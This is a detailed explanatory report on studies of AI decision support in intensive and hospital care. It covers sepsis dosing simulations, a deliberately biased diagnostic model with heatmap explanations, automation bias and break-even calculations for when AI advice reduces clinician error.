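# AI decision support in intensive care: does it reduce or increase clinician error?

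## What counts as a clinician error and how studies measure the effect of AI advice

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose heart, lungs, kidneys or other organs are failing or may fail within hours. Artificial intelligence (AI) decision support is software that learns from data and gives a clinician a prediction, alert, diagnosis or treatment recommendation, but leaves the decision to the clinician. Its advice can prevent mistakes, but clinicians sometimes follow bad advice and make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Researchers have tried to find out which effect is larger, using written patient cases, a simulated ward and trials on real patients, and their results conflict. The results differ partly because of the medicine and the software, and partly because of what each study counted as an error and whom it compared the advised clinicians with.

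### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Monitors, life-support machines, laboratory tests, scans and written notes produce data about an ICU patient around the clock, and many decisions can't wait for someone to read it all. Heavy workloads and fatigue make it even harder to keep track of a patient's condition (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024, *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*).

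Several of the experiments concern sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its own organs. Blood pressure often drops, leaving the organs with too little blood. Clinicians treat this mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill up the circulation, and vasopressors, chiefly the drug noradrenaline, which tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm. According to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The ICU physicians in that study chose widely different doses from identical information before they saw any AI advice.

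Clinicians can disagree even about the diagnosis. For *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (2016), Rhee, Kadri and colleagues asked physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, to sort five written cases into categories running from "none of the above" to septic shock. The 94 who replied (about one in six of those contacted) agreed poorly. Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.29. One case was deliberately easy, a patient with bacteria in the blood who went into shock and died, and 90 of the 94 labelled it septic shock. On the other four, κ was 0.11. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed no better than the rest. The official categories have since changed, but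 under the newer definition clinicians must still judge whether the patient has an infection at all.

Agreement is also low in emergency medicine. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a 2026 study of heart tracings, agreement (κ) was 0.399 for five emergency specialists and only 0.086 for five residents. These estimates are rough because the groups were small.

A clinician may also judge the same case differently on different occasions. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit*, a 2025 perspective article, divides error into bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, and noise, which scatters them. It reports a pilot study in which 20 ICU clinicians estimated the probability of death for a series of patients. Clinicians gave different estimates for the same patient, and when one case was repeated without warning, their second answers did not always match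 their first. The article also compares physicians with APACHE IV, a score that combines a fixed list of measurements by a fixed rule. Physicians had an AUC of 0.68 and APACHE IV had 0.83 for distinguishing patients who would die in hospital from those who would live, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is not fair because the two did not have the same information, but it does suggest that the unaided baseline (how well clinicians do on the task without AI advice) leaves room for improvement.

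### Kinds of advice, kinds of error

A diagnostic classifier puts a patient into a category, such as pneumonia or heart failure. A treatment recommender proposes an action. For example, the AI Clinician, the system tested in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, suggests a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline. It learned from the records of 17,083 ICU patients with sepsis and assigns each patient to one of 750 states. An alert interrupts the clinician when an estimated risk crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed patients but more false alarms. Language models, such as ChatGPT, read and write text, and can offer a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, raises the concern that fluent wording conveys more confidence than the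 content deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Any of these systems may add an explanation, meaning information about why it gave the advice.

Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Under-reliance is easy to forget because it leads to mistakes that clinicians might have made without AI. It may not be rare. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* cites research from other fields in which people found too many exceptions to an algorithm's output and became less accurate as a result.

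Errors caused by wrong advice can also be divided into commission and omission errors. A commission error is a wrong action taken because the system advised it, and an omission error is a needed action missed because the system did not prompt it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed with software that could warn them about dangerous drugs. If the software gave no warning about a dangerous drug and the student prescribed it, that counted as an omission error. If it flagged a safe drug and the student withheld a medicine the patient needed, that counted as a commission error, even though the student had left something out.

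Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research and concluded that decision support mostly improves performance, but that studies often overlook the new errors it can introduce. Researchers have to infer the bias from the errors they observe, and that inference isn't always sound. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed a wrong recommendation even though they had looked at all the information they needed to catch the mistake.

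A doctor can also over-rely on AI without being careless. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and consults an AI system that she believes, with good reason, to be more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% probability to a diagnosis that fits the symptoms. She treats the patient accordingly, but the patient turns out to have a different condition, for which the treatment is dangerous. This is over-reliance by definition, but it is hard to say what she should have done differently. A doctor who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will over-rely in a tenth of her cases, while quite possibly making fewer errors than before.

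### How studies score an error

The most direct method is to compare the clinician's answer with a confirmed diagnosis, which makes it easy to compare accuracy with and without AI. But this works only where a confirmed diagnosis exists, and Rhee and colleagues note that sepsis has no gold-standard test. Pinsky and colleagues warn that diagnoses taken from hospital records, such as billing codes, are proxies.

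Where there is no test for the right answer, a study can ask experts. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), by Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, used five-point severity ratings that 11 consultants from one Glasgow ICU had given to the same 60 sets of patient data. Agreement was only fair (κ = 0.383). The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on patients from another hospital database. Average agreement between pairs of classifiers was even lower (κ = 0.255). They found no reliable "super expert" whose ratings could serve as the standard, and a simple majority vote consistently gave worse models than a more selective consensus. A score against an expert panel therefore shows how closely clinicians match that panel, and another panel might have scored them differently. Such a score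 also penalizes an AI system wherever its judgment is better than the experts'.

A more modest standard doesn't require a single right answer and counts as errors only the answers that nearly everyone would reject. Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" advice as extreme under- or over-dosing of fluid or vasopressor. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. This standard is sensible for sepsis, but it tests clinicians on the mistakes that are easiest to see. Festor and colleagues concede that it may overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. It also provides no way to judge whether a dose in the ordinary range was too high.

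Trials on real patients mostly measure errors indirectly, through patient outcomes (what happened to the patient, such as death or length of stay) or process outcomes (what clinicians did, such as the time to treatment). Patient outcomes matter most and don't depend on anyone's opinion about the correct dose. But a patient may survive a bad decision or die after a good one, so a trial needs many patients to detect a real effect. A null result could mean that the advice was poor, that clinicians ignored it, or that better decisions made no difference to survival. Process outcomes reflect the decision more directly, but faster treatment helps only the patients who needed it.

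### The comparator and the net effect

Many studies of AI advice are vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written patient cases. Many of these use inserted errors, which are mistakes that researchers deliberately put into the advice to see whether clinicians catch them. Comparing clinicians who got wrong advice with those who got right advice measures susceptibility, or how much wrong advice worsens clinicians' decisions, but it does not show whether AI raises or lowers the total number of errors.

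*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category and 19.8% when it suggested a wrong one. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, which works out to an overall accuracy of about 62%. We can't tell from these figures whether the radiologists would have done better or worse without the suggestions. Some trials of language-model advice also compare right advice with wrong advice in this way.

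What's missing is the unaided baseline. With it, the calculation is short. Suppose the advice is right in a share *p* of cases. Then

aided accuracy = *p* × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

and AI reduces error when this exceeds the unaided accuracy. Take an invented example in which clinicians are right in 70% of cases unaided, 85% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, aided accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76%, a gain of six points. If it is right 60% of the time, the result is 67%, a loss of three. The break-even point is

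*p* = (unaided − wrong) / (right − wrong) = (70 − 40) / (85 − 40) = 66.7%.

Correct advice adds 15 points and wrong advice subtracts 30, so the system has to be right twice as often as it is wrong to break even.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment has all the ingredients, although it took place outside intensive care and the alerts were scripted rather than the output of a learning system. Each of 120 students prescribed for nine simulated patients: three without alerts, three with correct alerts, and three in which the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. They made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones. On these totals the break-even point is close to 60% correct. Since the researchers made the alerts wrong in half of the supported cases, pooling those cases would make alerts look harmful, at about 365 errors against 320. With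 alerts that were right 80% of the time, the same students would have made about 225. The headline result of an experiment like this depends heavily on a proportion that the experimenters choose. (The totals also count a potentially lethal prescription and a minor slip as one error each.)

The break-even calculation assumes that unaided clinicians do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This is often untrue, because a blurred scan or a misleading blood test may lead both to err. Suppose, in the invented example, that clinicians alone are right in 77.5% of the cases where the AI is right and only 40% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 70% when the AI is right 80% of the time, but it now falls as the cases the AI gets wrong become more common.

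| Share of advice that is right | Aided accuracy | Unaided, if both groups of cases are equally hard | Unaided, if AI and clinicians fail on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| 66.7% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 60% | 67% | 70% | 62.5% |

The last column has no break-even point because wrong advice does no harm there. Clinicians would have done just as badly without it.

That example assumes that wrong advice does not make clinicians less accurate on the cases that both they and the AI system find hard. But clinicians have little chance of noticing wrong advice on a case they already find confusing, and it can make them less accurate. If their accuracy with wrong advice falls from 40% to 20%, their overall accuracy with a system that is right 80% of the time is 72%, and the gain shrinks from six percentage points to two. Studies that insert errors into the advice can miss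 this effect, since researchers may place the errors in easy cases as well as hard ones. It is also possible for an AI system to fail on cases clinicians find easy. Its wrong advice then has more correct judgements to overturn, though clinicians are better placed to overrule it.

### Measuring influence when there is nothing to score

For a dose of fluid there may be no accuracy to put into the formula. Researchers can still measure how far the advice moved the decision. Nagendran and colleagues did this by showing the same patients to ICU doctors with and without a recommendation and comparing the doses. Another method asks each clinician for a decision before and after the advice and calculates

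influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Festor and colleagues used an influence score on their simulated ward, which divides the change in a doctor's decision by the difference between the AI's recommendation and her first plan. A doctor who first plans 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 275 has a score of 75 / 300 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it in full. Values in between indicate advice adaptation, a partial move towards the recommendation that a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss.

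The index is undefined when the advice equals the initial plan, because the formula divides by zero, and when the two are close, a trivial change produces a large score. Some of the movement may also be noise, since clinicians can change their answers to an identical case without any advice. The index also doesn't measure whether the change improves the decision, so a doctor who moves a quarter of the way towards a dangerous dose scores the same 0.25 as one who moves a quarter of the way towards a better one.

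## A biased diagnostic model and patients with acute respiratory failure

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs no longer get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out of it. Common causes are pneumonia (an infection of the lungs), heart failure (the heart pumps poorly and fluid backs up into the lungs) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (a lasting narrowing of the airways). A patient can have several of these at once, or none. Clinicians treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys shed fluid) and COPD with steroids, so a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to the wrong drug. Physicians can often work out the cause afterwards from the full record of the hospital stay, and researchers can then score diagnoses against it.

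In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 19 December 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians on this diagnosis with a model they had deliberately biased for some of the cases. They wanted to know how much the bias would hurt the clinicians' diagnoses, and whether clinicians would notice it if they could see which parts of an X-ray had produced the model's answer. The result matters to regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

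### Nine cases and three built-in biases

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They completed a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital clinicians. The evidence comes from general hospital medicine rather than intensive care specialists, although many patients with acute respiratory failure are admitted to an ICU.

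Each participant worked through nine written cases, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and separately judged how likely each of the three diseases was to be a cause. The first two cases came without AI and served as the baseline. The next six included an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The ninth included advice from a hypothetical colleague instead.

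Three of the six AI cases used a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, they biased one of the three scores. The study's registration on trials.co, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias. One always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the last gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and nobody told the clinicians whether a prediction was standard or biased.

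The study's biases exaggerate a fault that real models can have. A model trained on past records can learn a shortcut, an association that holds in the training data but is not a sound basis for a diagnosis. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk.

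The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations alongside the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. Each explanation was a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the regions of the X-ray that most influenced the score. They made the heatmaps with a common technique called Grad-CAM and showed them only for scores above 50.

### Small gains and a large loss

Without AI, clinicians got 73% of their judgements right. The table gives the published changes from that baseline; the other figures are arithmetic.

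| Advice shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy | Wrong judgements per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0% | 27.0 |
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | 75.9% | 24.1 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77.4% | 22.6 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | 61.7% | 38.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | 63.9% | 36.1 |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a short summary of the paper, reports that the 4.4-point gain and the 11.3-point fall were both statistically significant. Heatmaps seemed to help clinicians recover 2.2 of the points lost with the biased model, but that difference was not statistically significant. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that he found it interesting that the heatmaps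 did not protect clinicians, and read the results as a caution against over-reliance.

When clinicians saw the biased scores alone, most of the fall in accuracy came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the study's design, because the biased scores could only be wrong by being too high. Clinicians diagnosed diseases that their patients didn't have, and prescribing treatment for one of those diseases would have been a commission error.

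Accuracy on the biased diagnosis itself may have fallen by more than 11.3 points. The registered measure of accuracy counts all three judgements on a case, but only one of the model's three scores was biased. If the published figure uses that measure, it averages the effect of the biased score with the effects of two ordinary ones.

The gain from the standard model looks small, but there was probably little room for a larger one. Two years earlier, in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, the same group (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier for these three diseases on X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data from 1,618 patients. They compared it with a randomly chosen physician who had reviewed the patient's whole record. The classifier's AUC was 0.74 for pneumonia against the physician's 0.75, 0.79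 against 0.77 for heart failure, and 0.89 against 0.78 for COPD. Each comparison included only about 100 patients, so the estimates are rough. Advice of that quality helps mainly when the model's mistakes differ from the clinician's.

The reference diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain. When two physicians reviewed the same patient in the 2021 study, their agreement (κ) was 0.47 for pneumonia, 0.48 for heart failure and 0.56 for COPD. This is better than the agreement Rhee and colleagues found for sepsis, but still low enough that some of the 27 judgements per 100 counted as wrong are open to dispute.

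### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

The University of Michigan published two of the heatmaps. The standard model's heatmap coloured an area of the lung on the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heatmap coloured the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae on the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

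Every participant would have known that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but they also had to notice that the heatmap's colour lay on bone, understand that the score came from something other than infection, and disregard the score and return to the rest of the case. A heatmap helps little with the second step, because it shows where the influential part of the image is but not what the model detected there. Colour over the spine doesn't show that bone density indicates a patient's age. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

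When the classifier in the 2021 paper correctly diagnosed COPD, its heatmaps seemed to centre on the windpipe, where clinical guides don't tell doctors to look. Jabbour and colleagues thought this might be a real sign of the disease, since severe airway disease can narrow the windpipe. When the classifier was wrong, its heatmaps still fell on sensible parts of the chest. The plausibility of a heatmap therefore doesn't reliably show whether the diagnosis is correct. A clinician who distrusted scores with odd heatmaps would have caught the bias in the 2023 experiment, but could also reject good advice elsewhere.

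In 2021 the group had hoped that clinicians might recognize shortcuts and discount them, as with a heart failure score that depended partly on the presence of a pacemaker. The 2023 results count against that hope, at least for explanations given as heatmaps. If heatmaps worked as a warning, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one, but they helped by 2.2 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard one.

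### How often the model would have to be the standard one

The published changes allow a version of the break-even calculation with real figures. Let *p* be the share of cases in which clinicians get the standard model, while the rest get the biased one. For clinicians who see only scores, the average effect is zero when

*p* × 2.9 = (1 − *p*) × 11.3, so *p* = 11.3 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 79.6%.

With heatmaps the figure is 9.1 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 67.4%. This is calculated from the published averages; Jabbour and colleagues did not report it. Without explanations, the gain from roughly four cases with the standard model offsets the loss from one with the biased model. The researchers chose equal numbers of each, and at that ratio the average effect is a loss of 4.2 points without heatmaps and about 2.4 with them.

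The 80% break-even figure is the share of cases that get the standard model, not the accuracy a system needs, because the standard model is itself sometimes wrong. The figure is also sensitive to the small gain in the denominator, and would rise to 88% if the true gain were 1.5 points instead of 2.9. The drop from 80% to 67% is weak evidence for heatmaps because it also depends on small differences, of one or two points between the groups.

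An average effect of zero could also hide a good deal of harm. Suppose a hospital's software works normally for most patients but overdiagnoses pneumonia in those over 80, who make up a fifth of its cases. Clinicians' overall accuracy would hardly change, because they would do slightly better for younger patients and much worse for the oldest. The oldest would receive unnecessary antibiotics, and the real cause of their breathing trouble might go untreated.

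### From built-in bias to a classifier's own mistakes

Clinicians answering a web survey can't examine the patient, ask another question or see whether the first dose of a diuretic helps, any of which might correct a mistake at the bedside. They may also check advice more carefully when a wrong answer could harm a patient, which it couldn't in the survey. Participants were younger on average than clinicians in general. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with baseline. The order doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians who saw heatmaps and those who didn't, since the researchers assigned heatmaps at random. They registered the study in October 2023, more than eight months after data collection ended, so the registration can't show that they had fixed their measures in advance.

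In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that compared AI support with a control group, excluding simulations. They described the real-world clinical impact as unclear.

The bias was extreme, and a hospital that checked its software separately by age group ought to notice a model that finds pneumonia in every patient over 80. The Michigan group's next experiment instead used mistakes that a classifier had made without deliberate bias. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine states, almost all of them in hospital medicine, and registered their plan before collecting data. The classifier was still of the older kind, combining a network for X-rays with a simpler model for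 the other data. It made 135 predictions about 45 real patients, and the reported figures imply that it was right about 74% of the time, close to the unaided accuracy of the clinicians in the 2023 study.

The researchers focused on 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. For the conditions those predictions covered, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 47 to 75). Clinicians who saw the predictions were right 50% of the time (36 to 65), no better than chance. The difference was significant (p < 0.001). The intervals overlap because they include the large variation between patients and between clinicians, which the statistical model accounts for when comparing decisions made with and without AI. Wrong predictions increased unneeded treatments from 40% to 55% of decisions where the patient did not have the condition, and missed treatments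 from 31% to 41% of decisions where the patient did.

The 62% suggests that the classifier tends to fail on patients whom clinicians also find hard, although the 73% in the earlier study measured diagnosis rather than treatment. The wrong advice still lowered the clinicians' score by another 12 points.

If clinicians can't recognize bad predictions, software might withhold them. The 2025 experiment tested this by randomly assigning 134 of the clinicians to a version that replaced the 28 doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers identified those predictions using the correct diagnoses, which a working system would not have, so the test favored this approach. Accuracy was 55% (40 to 69), between the other two figures and not significantly different from the unaided 62%. Unneeded treatments returned to about their old level, at 41%, but missed treatments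 stayed at 42%, significantly higher than the 31% without AI.

These clinicians had to confirm that a deferral meant neither yes nor no before they could continue. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken it as a no anyway, or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily than the one without. They point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. Withholding a prediction therefore does not return clinicians to the decisions they would make without the model.

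When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Clinicians who had used decision support before recovered fully when the software withheld its predictions, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their recovery may not be due to familiarity with AI.

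## Safe and unsafe drug doses on a simulated intensive care ward

There is no agreed correct dose of noradrenaline in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London tested only whether ICU physicians would stop a dose that almost any specialist would call dangerous. They ran the experiment in a simulation room fitted out like an ICU bay and published it in *PLOS Digital Health* in February 2025. Thirty-eight ICU physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials, 152 with safe advice and 76 with unsafe advice.

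### One trial from start to finish

The researchers told the physicians that the AI tool had done well on past patient records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. In fact, there was no tool, and the researchers had made up all the recommendations.

One of the six patients is a 33-year-old woman whose heart valves are infected and leaking badly, and whose lungs are filling with fluid. The physician reads a handover note and a paper chart, looks at the monitor and can examine a mannequin. A researcher plays the bedside nurse and gives standard answers to questions. The physician then prescribes the next hour's fluid, in millilitres per hour, and noradrenaline, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (the unit for all noradrenaline doses below). The physician also gives a confidence rating and says whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion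 if they are senior themselves.

Next, a large screen by the bed shows the AI's dose with four explanations. In the safe version of this case, the AI advises 30 ml of fluid and 0.02 of noradrenaline, a small reduction from the 0.04 the patient is already getting. In the unsafe version, it advises 278 ml of fluid and 0.47 of noradrenaline, more than ten times her current noradrenaline dose. That much noradrenaline would tighten her blood vessels and make her heart pump against more resistance, so more blood would leak back through the valves and more fluid would collect in her lungs.

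The physician says how far she agrees and prescribes a second time. She again rates her confidence and can ask for help. The researchers then ask whether she would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically. They added this question because a physician can prefer a different dose without thinking the AI's dose would endanger the patient.

Each physician had four safe trials and two unsafe ones. The first trial was always safe, to build some trust in the tool. In one of the unsafe trials, the nurse tried to talk the physician out of the decision.

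### How many doses the physicians stopped

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing the advice | 57% | 36% |
| Did either | 92% | between 36% and 65% (arithmetic) |

Physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe doses (83%, interval 75 to 91%) and about 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%, interval 21 to 37%), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). The test treated all the trials as independent although each physician contributed six, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals. However, the difference is too large to be explained by this.

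According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations. That figure includes physicians who would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior opinion, because Festor and colleagues assumed the senior would most likely have rejected it. Counting these physicians raised the figure from 83% to 92%, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.08). The abstract compares the 92% with the 29% of safe doses stopped, a figure that leaves out requests for help. Festor and colleagues did not publish the matching figure for safe advice, but it must be at least 36%, the share of safe trials in which physicians asked for an opinion.

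The 44 stopped safe doses may have been a case of under-reliance, but "safe" here only meant that the dose wasn't extreme. The safe advice for a 50-year-old man with pneumonia was 900 ml of fluid in an hour and no noradrenaline, and a physician worried about his lungs might reasonably have stopped it. Nobody knows how many of the 44 doses would have been better than the physician's own. Still, an AI system can only improve on current practice by sometimes recommending doses that physicians wouldn't have chosen, and physicians who stop three in ten safe doses may well stop many of the good unusual ones too.

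### How far the advice moved their own prescriptions

Physicians changed their own prescription after seeing the AI's in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). Fluid doses changed by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. Noradrenaline doses changed by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice.

Physicians were nearly three times as likely to stop an unsafe dose as a safe one, but there is no good evidence that unsafe advice influenced their own prescriptions less. Festor and colleagues describe it as less influential, and the fluid figures fit that description, but physicians shifted their noradrenaline doses eight times as far after unsafe advice as after safe advice. The unsafe noradrenaline doses were much further from what physicians had planned, so moving the same fraction of the way changed the prescription by more. The influence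 score from the first section of this report adjusts for this, and it showed no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

The physicians still stayed well short of the dangerous doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), analysed the 19 participants with usable gaze data. The physicians' final noradrenaline doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 after unsafe advice, compared with 0.04 after safe advice.

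The simulated ward study had no group that reconsidered its doses without seeing advice, but the Imperial group's earlier experiment with written cases did include a comparison without advice. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) gave 86 ICU doctors 16 cases each on a computer, the first four for practice. The cases were drawn from 24 real patients, and the advice came from a real system, the AI Clinician. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the AI's dose, some with the AI's dose and an explanation, and some with the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients in the database. The table shows the average difference from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

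| Information shown | Fluid (ml/hour) | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect and the peer information did not. However, the measure counts a difference in either direction as positive, and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even if neither saw any advice. The 70 ml difference for peer information (p = 0.87) suggests how large such differences can be, so the 90 ml difference for the AI's advice probably overstates its effect.

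The results also do not establish that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues. The AI gave one number, whereas the peer information was a plot of many doses, and the recommended changes differed in size. A fair test would have shown doctors the same dose, labelled as coming from either the AI or their peers.

Doctors' prescriptions became less varied when the AI's recommendation was lower than the average unaided dose, but more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors raised their doses to follow it and others didn't.

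Experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed the AI. More experienced doctors chose noradrenaline doses slightly closer to the AI's, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.086), and experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. For fluid doses, there was no relationship. Doctors' general attitudes to AI also did not predict how closely they followed its recommendations.

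### Senior colleagues and a persuasive nurse

On the simulated ward, experience affected whether physicians asked for help much more than whether they stopped an unsafe dose. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and more experienced physicians stopped 83%. The difference was not significant and is smaller than the standard error of either figure. (These two percentages can't average to the overall 83%, so at least one of the three must be slightly off.) But the juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and the seniors 28% (p < 0.0001). The juniors either stopped the dose or asked for help for 94% of unsafe recommendations and the seniors for 91%, which was also not a significant difference.

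The researchers had planned to compare junior and senior doctors, but they seem to have changed how they defined the two groups. The registration, as copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva (*Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*), classes only the most junior grade of doctor as junior and counts registrars as senior. The published comparison divides doctors by years of experience instead.

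Unsafe advice prompted physicians to ask for help more often. They wanted another opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice (p = 0.016). After safe advice they wanted one in 36%, which was not significantly different from the starting level. The published percentages imply that physicians failed to stop about 13 unsafe doses, and that they had asked for help in roughly seven of those trials but not in the other six.

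The requests also tended to come from the physicians who most needed help. For an 84-year-old woman with a urinary infection, the unsafe noradrenaline dose was 0.75, about eight times the safe one, and it visibly shifted what the group prescribed. The shift was not apparent among physicians who had not asked for help. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might be allowed to use some tools only when senior advice is available.

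That would be a sensible rule, but the experiment didn't test whether it works, because no senior came to the bedside. On a real ward, a senior might be asleep or busy with another patient, or might have seen the AI's dose before forming a view. Asking had no drawback for the physicians in the simulation. They asked after more than a third of the safe recommendations, and few units could provide a senior opinion that often.

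The nurse's part tested whether a colleague could make things worse. She made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the dose. If the physician had decided to stop it, she pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had, asked what the point of new technology was if they didn't use it, and suggested that a family might find out they had gone against it. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop. The abstract describes this as physicians changing their own dose, but the nurse was arguing about whether to stop the AI's dose. With only 38 physicians, the true rate of giving way could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

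The script had the nurse argue against whichever decision the physician made. If a physician had decided to let the unsafe dose run, she objected, asking for instance how they could know that the AI had ever seen a patient like this one. If physicians missed unsafe doses as often in these trials as in the unsafe trials overall, she had about six chances to prevent a mistake. She never did, because the only two physicians who changed their minds went from stopping the dose to accepting it. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that a doubtful colleague will change the mind of a doctor who has accepted bad advice.

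### Where the physicians looked, and what the explanations did

Explanations are supposed to help physicians recognize bad advice. The Imperial group tracked physicians' eyes with glasses to see whether they used explanations this way on the simulated ward. The tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians, and only six of those 19 were seniors, although seniors made up 55% of the full group.

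The eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002), an increase of 37%. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations in unsafe trials and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

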